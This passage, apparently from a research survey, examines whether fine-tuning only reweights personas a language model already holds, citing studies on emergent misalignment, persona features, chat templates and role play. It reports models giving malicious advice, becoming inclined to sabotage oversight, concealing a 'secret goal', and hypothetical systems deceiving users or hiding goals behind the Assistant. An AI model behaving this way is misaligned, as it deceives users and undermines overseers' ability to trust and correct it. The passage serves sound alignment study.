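The result also depends on what we count as a speaker. If we split the second speaker into two, one having a helpful day and one having an unhelpful day, training would seem to change only the weights. If we split speakers finely enough, the third premise becomes true of almost any training, which makes it uninformative. To test the premise, we have to fix the list of speakers in advance and require each one to stay the same from one subject to the next.

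### Weak penalties and long training

As β gets smaller, the tilt has more effect. With β = 0.1, both speakers in the example are helpful more than 99.9% of the time, and their weights are 0.80 and 0.20. A reader who learned only that a reply was helpful would get the same weights from Bayes' rule. So the second speaker keeps a fifth of the weight however strongly fine-tuning rewards helpfulness, and it keeps any habits and opinions that don't affect the reward.

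Without a penalty, the objective no longer depends on the starting model. If one reply earns the highest reward, the optimum is to write that reply every time, which leaves nothing of the original mixture. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum would be a single reply even with a perfect reward. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation and other tasks.

In practice, training stops before it reaches that point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has diverged from its starting point by a certain amount. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm, also limits how far the model moves at each step. A model that has had only a little training may therefore resemble π* for some value of β, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it. The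 longer training continues without a penalty, the less we can infer about the result from the original mixture.

The penalty also limits how new a behavior can be. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no reply can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as it was. This limit is 7.4 times for β = 0.5 and 485 million times for β = 0.05. With a weak enough penalty, a reply that the base model would almost never have written can become routine, which looks just like a new skill to someone who sees only the replies.

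### Broad changes after narrow training

The derivation shows that reinforcement learning generally does more than change weights, but not how much more in practice. The best-known evidence that reweighting matters is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

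In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects didn't become misaligned.

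A mixture over speakers explains why the change spreads. People who give dangerous advice about brakes are more likely to be malicious or joking, and such people also give bad advice about money. Marks and colleagues mention that a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, and both answers fit a nineteenth-century writer.

How fine-tuning changes the model largely depends on what the prompt implies about the speaker. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same insecure code doesn't produce broad misalignment if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Suppose a well-meaning assistant writes code with a security flaw once in a thousand requests, and a malicious one does so half the time. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 500. If the user has asked for flawed code to show to a class,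 both assistants will usually provide it, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

There is a simpler explanation for this control, though: a model that already writes insecure code on request has a low loss on those examples, so training changes it little. The persona account better explains why a model that does change becomes malicious in general, not just worse at coding.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. We would expect this from the formula for π*, since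 a malicious speaker's final weight increases with its starting weight.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse: after the training on insecure code, 200 benign examples removed it completely. This suggests a change in the weights on speakers, because a model that had to relearn how to be helpful would presumably need more examples. But it doesn't fit literal conditioning, where the 6,000 earlier examples would still count. Two hundred examples could outweigh them only if each contained about thirty times as much evidence as an earlier one, or if the insecure code had made a misaligned speaker only slightly more likely than a helpful one. Gradient descent doesn't count all past examples equally, so recent ones may have more influence.

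Narrow training does not always cause broad misalignment. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on text by real people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment is uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build on differences that the model already had. If it had chosen one malicious character for every question, the misalignment would have been more even.

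Another experiment fits the looser model better than the strict one. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin speaking. Under strict conditioning, the statements would be evidence about whoever wrote them, and the writer used English. The model instead seems to have learned a fact about a character from descriptions of that character.

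### Persona features and the Assistant axis

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, we should find that character inside the model before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. They then compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered the model with the 1,000 most promising features.

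Of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, the most effective was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". Steering the original model towards it made the model misaligned, and steering fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. Marks and colleagues note that it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, as we'd expect if fine-tuning had selected a type of character that the base model had already learned.

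But the method is biased towards this result. A tool trained on pretraining text describes the model in terms of concepts from that text, so it would probably miss a concept that fine-tuning had created. Marks and colleagues similarly worry that the features researchers can interpret may be mostly those that existed before fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds another bias by choosing features partly by their descriptions and prioritizing those about toxic content or uncensored personas. Wang and colleagues avoided this second bias by selecting features for their effect on behavior before interpreting them.

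In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models to play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each character and looked for the directions along which the characters differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to characters like reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end. They then defined an *Assistant axis* as the difference between the default Assistant's activations and the average for the other roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on another identity completely.

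For Gemma 2 27B, the researchers could also test the base model by giving it the answers that the chat model had written in character. The main directions of variation were almost the same as in the chat model. So the base model already distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it reads them, although the test doesn't show how readily it would write as any of them. Lu and colleagues also found that steering base models along the Assistant axis mainly promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. This is good evidence that the Assistant developed from older characters, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning left those characters unchanged.

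Fine-tuning appears to create some new features. Marks and colleagues cite comparisons that found features specific to chat models, which made up under 1% of the total in one study. Many of them concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions or the tokens that mark turns in a chat. Even a few new features can matter a lot if they control when the model refuses.

### Skills that no speaker had

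Reweighting can't give a model an ability that none of its speakers had. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles through fine-tuning, seemingly from scratch. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes another possible case. Its 7-billion-parameter base model struggled at chess but surpassed leading open-source reasoning models at the game after supervised training and reinforcement learning.

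It is hard to tell new abilities from hidden ones by performance alone. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a "wrapper" that made an ability seem to have disappeared, and a few more training steps on a related task brought the ability back.

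*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how few parameters need to be trained to get most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, but changing them could be enough to select a skill the model already has.

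Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model has learned from its training examples:

EDL = Σ_i ℓ_i − n L_test

Here ℓ_i is the model's penalty on example i just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average penalty on new examples. The difference is how much predictive information the model has absorbed from the examples.

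The measure is a rough test of the third premise. If an ideal Bayesian reader only reweights speakers and settles on one that started with weight w, the total extra penalty is at most log₂(1/w) bits. Selecting a speaker with a weight of one in a million therefore takes no more than 20 bits. A very small penalty is strong evidence of selection, but a larger one doesn't prove that the model has learned something new, because gradient descent is less efficient than an ideal reader. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can unlock much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information.

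New skills are not a serious problem for the persona selection model. The Assistant can keep its character while the network gets better at chess, just as a person who learns chess remains the same person. But new skills do contradict the strict premise that fine-tuning only changes the weights on speakers, because the Assistant now writes moves that the base model's version of it would not have found.

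### Worse predictions of other people's text

Changing the weights on speakers should do little lasting harm to a model's predictions of ordinary text. If fine-tuning reduces the weight on newspaper reporters by a factor of a million, the opening paragraphs of a news story restore that weight. The total extra penalty for the story is at most log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, or about 0.014 nats per token over a thousand tokens.

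*Predicting vs. Acting* tested versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and recent news. The versions trained with human feedback predicted every collection less well than their base models did, even collections of chats with assistants, where reweighting towards the Assistant ought to have helped.

The researchers got stronger evidence from a second test, in which they trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The models trained with human feedback generally still did worse. If the human feedback had only lowered the weight on reporters, further training on news should have quickly restored it. The lasting gap suggests that the feedback also changed how the model predicts each speaker.

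The models' own writing had become unusually uniform. When the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the answers on average. Some of this could come from concentrating the weight on one speaker, but most people don't repeat the same ten words that often. The tilt within each speaker explains this better, because it keeps increasing the probability of phrases that graders like.

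The tilt can also damage *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if answers to which it gives a probability of 60% are right 60% of the time. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that the probabilities of larger language models are well calibrated. Suppose that a base model correctly gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and chooses between them with those probabilities. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer. On average the two answers earn 0.6 and 0.4, so with β = 0.1 the probability of choosing the first becomes

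0.6 exp(6) / (0.6 exp(6) + 0.4 exp(4)) = 0.92

But the first answer is still right only 60% of the time. The probability is now a rule for choosing an answer, so anyone who read it as a degree of confidence would find the model far too confident.

High confidence alone doesn't prove poor calibration. The trained models in *Predicting vs. Acting* were most confident when they continued their own text, but a model that samples from its own probabilities is well calibrated about the text it produces, whatever those probabilities are. On text written by people, these models spread a little probability over slightly more tokens than base models did.

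Other evidence suggests that much of the base model's behavior survives outside chats. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when they gave it the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax. That text had no Assistant for the model to play, so a new weight on the Assistant's character doesn't obviously explain the refusal.

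### Separating the prior from the likelihood

A more direct test measures how quickly examples change a model's behavior. In the simplest case, the log odds on a speaker after n examples are b + cn, where b is the log prior odds and c is the evidence in each example. If fine-tuning changes only the weights on speakers, then b changes and c stays the same, so the line moves up or down. If fine-tuning changes what the speakers would say, the slope c generally changes as well.

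To tell whether fine-tuning lowered the prior odds or weakened the evidence from each example, we need the whole curve of the speaker's probability against the number of examples. Suppose a malicious speaker starts with odds of one to a thousand and each malicious example adds 0.5 nats of evidence, so that 14 examples bring it to even odds. Fine-tuning could raise this to 28 examples either by dividing the prior odds by another thousand or by halving the evidence per example. The speaker's probability would take about 9 examples to rise from 10% to 90% in the first case, the same as before fine-tuning, and about 18 in the second. The discounted curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted allows the same comparison, with γ in place of c.

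Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should change both the starting log odds on a speaker and the amount a reply adds to them. In the two-speaker example, training lowers the starting log odds on the second speaker from 0 to −0.99. It also raises the amount an unhelpful reply adds from 1.39 to 2.37 nats, because the first speaker now hardly ever writes one. After one unhelpful reply the two changes cancel, so the second speaker's weight is 0.80 with or without the training.

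Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a curve of this kind to small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues. A little supervised fine-tuning on one concept mainly changed the prior, while more of it also changed the probabilities of examples under each concept. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed those probabilities for every concept and even lowered them for the concept it was supposed to favour.

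Arora and colleagues then compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had a lower prior on harmful behavior, but enough examples of that behavior still brought it out. They take this as further evidence that such training mostly changes the prior. With any positive slope, the log odds eventually reach zero and the behavior returns, so their conclusion depends on the fitted parameters and not on the return alone.

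Those parameters need caution, because curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the real models about equally well, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. If the curve only happens to fit the data, its "prior" parameter may not measure a prior. The GINC experiments are more convincing because the researchers knew the true prior, and the fitted one roughly matched it before fine-tuning. These experiments suggest that the third premise is a fair approximation for light supervised training and a poor one for heavier training or preference optimisation.

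### Agency outside the persona

If fine-tuning changes more than the weights on speakers, it might also give the system aims that don't belong to any of its characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this.

In the *operating-system view*, the network is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, and any aims belong to the characters it simulates. Pretraining teaches the network to model a huge variety of people pursuing goals, and nearly all later training consists of dialogues that a helpful person could have taken part in. Adapting an existing character is therefore an easier way to earn the reward than building a new kind of agent. A relaxed form of the view allows for small additions, such as a filter on what the simulation may output. The formula for π* has this structure, because exp(r(x)/β) acts on every speaker's replies in the same way, like a filter after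 the mixture.

In the *router view*, training also builds a mechanism that decides which persona to use. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system deceives its users even though neither persona lies.

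This view is more plausible than it might seem, because a speaker's average of exp(r/β) depends on the prompt, so training can raise the same speaker's weight on one question and lower it on another. Suppose that Alice starts with a weight of 0.9 and Bob with 0.1, that β is 0.2, and that the model earns a reward of 1 for denying knowledge of the Olympics. Before training, Alice would deny it 1% of the time and Bob 99%. At the optimum, Bob's weight on these questions rises to 0.87, and Alice, who keeps the other 0.13, falsely denies knowing the answer in 60% of her replies. On questions about other recent events, where the reward is for correct answers, Bob's weight would fall.

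The *shoggoth view*, named after an alien creature, holds that the network is an agent with its own goals and plays the Assistant only because this serves them. Reinforcement learning can produce agency without any characters. For example, networks that started from random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. In one experiment, a chat model's preferences affected text that it wrote for the user's side of a dialogue. An agent that stayed in character whenever this served its goals would also be hard to detect from its replies, because they would look like the Assistant's.

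The main evidence against this view is that, outside chats, fine-tuned models usually continue text much as base models do and show few signs of consistent goals. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after pretraining would give non-persona agency more opportunity to develop. But they didn't find that the persona selection model became a worse guide to behavior during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training.

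## Labelled turns and the question of who speaks in a chat

The first three premises are about the speakers a chat model can produce. The fourth is that the Assistant's earlier turns in a conversation are evidence about who the Assistant is. Nora and Tom's letters were unsigned, so a reader had to work out who was writing, but every turn in a chat has a label. The program behind the chat uses a *chat template* to combine a list of messages into one text, with a marker before each message that gives its role. The usual roles are *system* (for a developer's instructions, known as the system prompt), *user* and *assistant*. Many templates have another role for the output of tools such as calculators. To get a reply, the program adds the marker that opens an assistant turn and lets the model continue, so the next speaker is already labelled when the model starts writing.

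### A known role with unknown traits

The name still leaves the character open. A script may show that the butler speaks next without showing whether he is honest. We can add this to the mixture by separating the role, which the template supplies, from the traits z, which it doesn't:

p(next turn | chat) = Σ_z p(next turn | Assistant, z, chat) p(z | Assistant, chat)

The fourth premise is about the last factor. Earlier turns can change the weights on the Assistant's traits only if more than one set of traits has some weight when the chat begins.

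Some older dialogue systems received the speaker's identity as an input, so they didn't have to infer it. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) first trained an LSTM on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation without identifying the speakers. It gave its location as Los Angeles and then Madrid, and its age as 16 and then 18. The researchers then gave each speaker a vector, a list of numbers learned along with the network's weights. The network received this vector at every word, and it stayed the same in all of that person's conversations. People who answered alike ended up with similar vectors, so one British-sounding user's answers could help the network predict another's. The vectors lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each word, from 47.2 to 42.2.

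In this design, the vector fixes the speaker's traits before the conversation starts. Earlier turns show what the speaker has already said, but they can't change who the speaker is. The label "assistant" alone can't fix every trait like this, because developers use it for tutors, sales agents and companions. If it could, the Assistant would be consistent because training had fixed its character, and the fourth premise would be false.

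### When the Assistant's earlier turns matter

Let w be the weight on some trait. If an earlier turn adds a small amount k to the log odds of that trait, the weight changes by about k × w(1 − w), where w(1 − w) is the slope of the S-shaped curve that converts log odds to probabilities. The change is about 0.21k when w = 0.3 and about 0.0001k when w = 0.0001.

Suppose that 30% of the chats in the training data have a playful Assistant, who jokes in 40% of turns, and the rest have a formal one, who jokes in 2%. Suppose also that after training, the model gives a probability of only 0.01% to a dishonest Assistant, who makes a false statement in 40% of turns, compared with 2% for an honest one. The likelihoods are the same for both traits, but because the priors differ, a single joke has a very different effect from a single false statement.

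| Trait | Weight before | Weight after one revealing turn | Chance of another such turn, before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | 0.30 | 0.90 | 13.4% | 36.0% |
| Dishonest | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 2.00% | 2.08% |

The fourth premise can therefore be true of an Assistant's tone and nearly false of its honesty. A model that starts out nearly certain the Assistant is honest can still change its estimate, but it needs more evidence to do so. If each false statement were independent evidence, three in a row would raise the weight on a dishonest Assistant to 44%.

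How much earlier turns reveal about a speaker also depends on the setting. A system prompt that asks for a playful host might raise the weight on playfulness from 0.30 to 0.98, and another joke would then add almost no evidence. Earlier turns count most when a trait varies between settings and nothing else in the text establishes it.

The persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues are evidence that training doesn't fix every trait in place. Filling in enough answers in the Assistant's turns changed how chat models answered next, even for personas that started with a low probability. The format was narrow, though, because all the questions were the same kind of yes-or-no question.

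### The user's turns as evidence

The earlier formula for the fourth premise did not count the user's turns as evidence about the Assistant, but they can be, because people speak differently to different characters. Li and colleagues built a second model that combined the speaker's vector with the vector of the person addressed. They trained it partly on scripts of the comedy *Friends*, in which Ross often talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. A reader can therefore infer from Ross's tone which of them is listening.

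If a_i are the Assistant's turns and u_i are the user's, the full formula is

p(z | chat) ∝ p(z | Assistant) × Π_i p(a_i | z, text before a_i) × Π_i p(u_i | z, text before u_i)

The last product depends on what the user knows. If the user knows only what the Assistant's turns show about its character, then given the text so far, the user's next message is equally likely whatever z is, so it adds no evidence about z. But if the first message is "Captain, we're taking on water," the user probably already knows that the Assistant is playing a ship's captain in a game, and the message is evidence for that character.

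In ordinary dialogue, the speakers often know each other from outside the text, so a base model has reason to treat how they address each other as strong evidence about who they are. In a chat with a stranger, an accusation of lying may be a mistake or a joke, and a model that has learned this should give the accusation less weight.

### Turn markers aren't neutral

Xie and colleagues' proof assumes a limit on how much evidence a delimiter can give about the concept. Newlines roughly meet this condition, since nearly all kinds of text contain them. Turn markers don't, because they occur mostly in transcripts of conversations with an Assistant. Suppose nearly every such transcript opens with a user marker, and only one in a million other documents does. The marker then adds 13.8 nats of evidence for the Assistant before the user has asked for anything. So the starting weight on the Assistant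 in a chat is already a posterior, and much of the evidence behind it comes from the markers. Later markers add little, because a chat with any character in it will contain more of them.

Turn markers also make it harder to guarantee that examples will reveal a different speaker. Suppose the examples come from a conspiracy theorist whose ordinary documents contain a turn marker once in a million tokens, while Assistant transcripts contain one in every hundred. The delimiter's error term in the proof is then at least 2 log(0.01/0.000001) = 18.4 nats per example. Each example must supply more evidence than that for the theorem to apply, though a real prompt may succeed with much less.

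Small details of a chat template can change who a model infers wrote a message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked chat models who had written an earlier message. The template of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, adds an empty reasoning block to earlier Assistant messages. For messages labelled as the Assistant's, the model gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.79 with the block and 0.10 without it. When the block was removed but the model could reason before answering, it answered "you" for 63% of these messages.

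### What happens outside the Assistant's turns

If the markers supply so much of the evidence, removing them should make the model more likely to write as other speakers. Marks and colleagues saw this when Claude Opus 4.6 continued an unformatted request for a cat poem as part of a programming notebook, which suggests that the Assistant's habit of answering requests depends partly on the chat format. But a single continuation can't show how general this is, and the refusal to continue the anthrax instructions, which also had no chat formatting, is evidence against the prediction.

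The markers also don't guarantee that the model will reply as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a chat message that contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder programmers use. The model replied with many lines of code, apparently from a program that sends requests to an AI model. Anthropic's format labels the turns with the ordinary words "Human" and "Assistant". Such a program could contain the same words, and the placeholder made a program more likely than a conversation.

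A third test shows the Assistant's preferences in the user's text. A Human turn promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The turn broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then made 50 variants by pairing five tasks the model preferred with five it avoided, and swapping heads and tails. The chat model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

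If the Assistant's traits affected only its own turns, the chat model should also have stayed near 50%, since a fair coin doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict situations in which things go as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, including the user. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning made the model less likely to write anything that leads to a harmful request. Researchers could test this with two harmless tasks, one that the Assistant prefers and one that it finds dull. They could also put the coin into a conversation between two people, with no Assistant. The coin would still be biased if the Assistant's traits had spread to every character, but not if the model had only learned to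 predict events that favour the Assistant.

Chat models are also unconvincing when they play users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that models trained to write users' turns matched human behavior better than assistants prompted to play users. GPT-4o's score in simulated coding and math conversations dropped from 74.6% to 57.4% when one of these trained models played the user. The prompted assistants may be less realistic because the Assistant's traits leak into the user's turns, or because they lack practice at writing like a user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), a chat model continues under the user's marker after an Assistant reply, a setup closer to the coin test. The paper measures whether the new turn responds to that reply, not whether the user has the Assistant's traits.

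### How networks represent their own turns

The two-level model assumes that a network uses the role in the marker. Li and colleagues tested this on 25 open-weight models by placing the same neutral text in an Assistant, a user or a system message. In 13 models, the internal states for the Assistant version differed distinctly from those for the other two. When asked who wrote the message, seven of these 13 models recognised it as their own, but none of the other 12 did. If the two abilities were unrelated, a split this clear would have a 0.004 probability of occurring by chance.

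The researchers then took the Assistant version and replaced the network's values along eight directions per layer with those from the user version. In all seven setups, covering six models, the share of "you" answers fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made the models more likely to claim a user's message as their own, though in some cases only slightly.

A guessing game tested something closer to the fourth premise. An earlier message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if that message was in an Assistant turn, and make a guess if it was in a user turn. Two of the models that could recognise their own messages did not make this distinction. In five setups the models did make it under at least one version of the instructions. In every such case, at least one of the two edits shifted the model between guessing and waiting in the predicted direction,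 and neither edit shifted it the other way. These models therefore act on facts about themselves that they read in their own turns. But the message stated the fact outright, whereas the fourth premise is about traits that a reader has to infer.

The first level of the two-level model is less well supported for the 12 models whose states don't single out the Assistant's messages. In these models, a user's rudeness might change the estimate of the Assistant almost as much as the Assistant's own rudeness would. Researchers could test this by putting the same rude message in either the user's turn or the Assistant's and comparing the next replies.

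In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for separate representations of the user's and the Assistant's emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They generated dialogues in which each side had a randomly chosen emotion, and measured the model's activations during each side's turns. The model represented the Assistant's anger in an Assistant turn much as it represented the user's anger in a user turn. It had a different representation for the anger of whoever wasn't speaking, which was again similar for both roles. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" didn't change the results in any important way.

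So this model appears to represent emotions according to who is currently speaking, without treating the Assistant differently from other speakers. This fits the idea that the model uses the same mechanisms for every character. But emotions can change with every turn, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing representation of a character's emotion that stayed active throughout a conversation. They suggest that the network might retrieve such information from earlier text when needed. Lasting traits could work the same way, but the experiment didn't cover them.

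### Reasoning before the answer

Many chat models write out their reasoning before they answer. The template puts this text inside the Assistant's turn but separates it from the answer. If the reasoning is the Assistant's thoughts, the account predicts that it will reveal the Assistant's traits, perhaps more clearly than the answer does, because people are often more candid in private. But the reasoning may instead be only a calculation that helps the network write the answer, in which case it needn't have a character. Marks and colleagues leave the question open.

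Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models reject an error more often when it also appears outside their own reasoning. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check the work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory. Adding the labelled copy raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On mathematical problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim in its own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. The effect was weaker in models trained to reason. In gpt-oss-20B it wasn't significant, and in Qwen3-30B it was significant only for the memory label.

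These results fit the view that models treat reasoning as their own speech, since people rarely interrupt themselves to announce a mistake. But the outside labels came with a second copy of the claim, set apart from the rest of the text. For Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues found that a boundary around the claim, without a role label, accounted for part of the increase. The models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so a model that doesn't mention an error hasn't necessarily relied on it.

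Two examples from Marks and colleagues give conflicting evidence on whether a model's reasoning and answer express the same character. In the first, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model named the goal as making paperclips, planned to hide it, and then gave an ordinary answer, as a character with a secret would. In the second, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer by calling it incorrect, then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to such questions. None of these experiments included the stronger test of putting signs of a trait only in the reasoning and checking whether the trait appears in answers on unrelated subjects.

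### Role play at the user's request

When a user asks the Assistant to play a pirate, the Assistant becomes an author and the pirate becomes its character. A threat from the pirate is then weak evidence about the Assistant, just as Crane's lie was weak evidence about Vera's honesty. If this account is right, the pirate's traits should show in the pirate's lines and largely disappear when the role-play ends.

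Asking a model to play a role can change more than the style of its answers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured Gemma-3-27B's preferences among 500 tasks, with each of 15 personas and with none. The model has no system role, so the persona description has to go in the user's message. Some personas clearly changed the model's preferences. The preferences of a persona that claimed to have subjective experience were close to those of a poet persona (a correlation of 0.79). This fits the idea that traits come in bundles, but it doesn't show whether the changes outlast the role.

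Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how far a role spreads. They trained a linear classifier to separate true from false answers in the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, then replayed a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, the classifier rated false answers about chakras as truer than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, but on general factual questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. The role was therefore mostly confined to its subject, but it also affected some of what the model represented about itself. Accuracy on questions such as whether it was a large language model fell from 90% to 63%.

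In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The classifier's ratings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The ratings would not swing this way if Gemma treated the script as evidence about a single speaker with fixed beliefs, so it seems to treat the two characters as separate speakers even though both are language models. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play rather than a change in what the model believes.

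Their replayed conversations also bear directly on the fourth premise. Gemma hadn't written the Assistant's turns in them, yet the effects resembled those of a live conversation on the same subject. The earlier turns mattered because of their content and position, regardless of who wrote them. But Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and didn't establish that the representations they measured cause the model's answers.

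### An author behind the Assistant

The latent variable might also be an author telling a story about an AI. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant in such a story doesn't plan its own downfall, so its early turns could be identical to those of an Assistant who stays helpful to the end. In that case the early turns have a likelihood ratio of one, and even a long record of good behavior is not evidence against the story.

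Story-like events would be better evidence. Suppose a thriller starts with a weight of 0.1%, and the Assistant then finds a secret memo about its own replacement. If this happens in one thriller out of 20 and in one ordinary transcript out of 10,000, it multiplies the odds of a thriller by 500 and raises its weight to a third. The account therefore predicts that an Assistant could change suddenly at a dramatic moment, without any earlier lapse. A change in behavior alone wouldn't prove that an author was responsible, because the memo also gives the Assistant a motive.

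Events that the Assistant can't control, such as the coin flip, are more informative. A thriller writer would probably want the coin flip to result in the poisoned water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always avoided that outcome, which is evidence against a thriller writer but not against an author who wants things to go well for the Assistant. The paperclip goal does suggest a source in fiction, because it is standard in stories about AI takeover and Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that the model's training encouraged it. But a character copied from those stories would name the same goal even if no author were planning a plot.

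Lampinen and colleagues also tested explicit fiction by having a user ask for a story and putting a science-fiction story in the Assistant's reply. The classifier's ratings changed much less than after the role-play conversations. They changed somewhat more than with other stories when the story was about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious. The account predicts both results if the model distinguishes the Assistant who writes a story from the characters in it, and if that distinction is harder to keep when a character resembles the Assistant.

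Stories can have a more lasting effect when a model is trained on them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories with two contrasting characters later behaved like the one who more closely resembled an assistant, even in the first turn of a conversation. The same pattern appeared for other personas, whether set by a system prompt or picked up by base models from a few examples. These experiments did not test whether a model also infers an author with a plot in mind during a chat.
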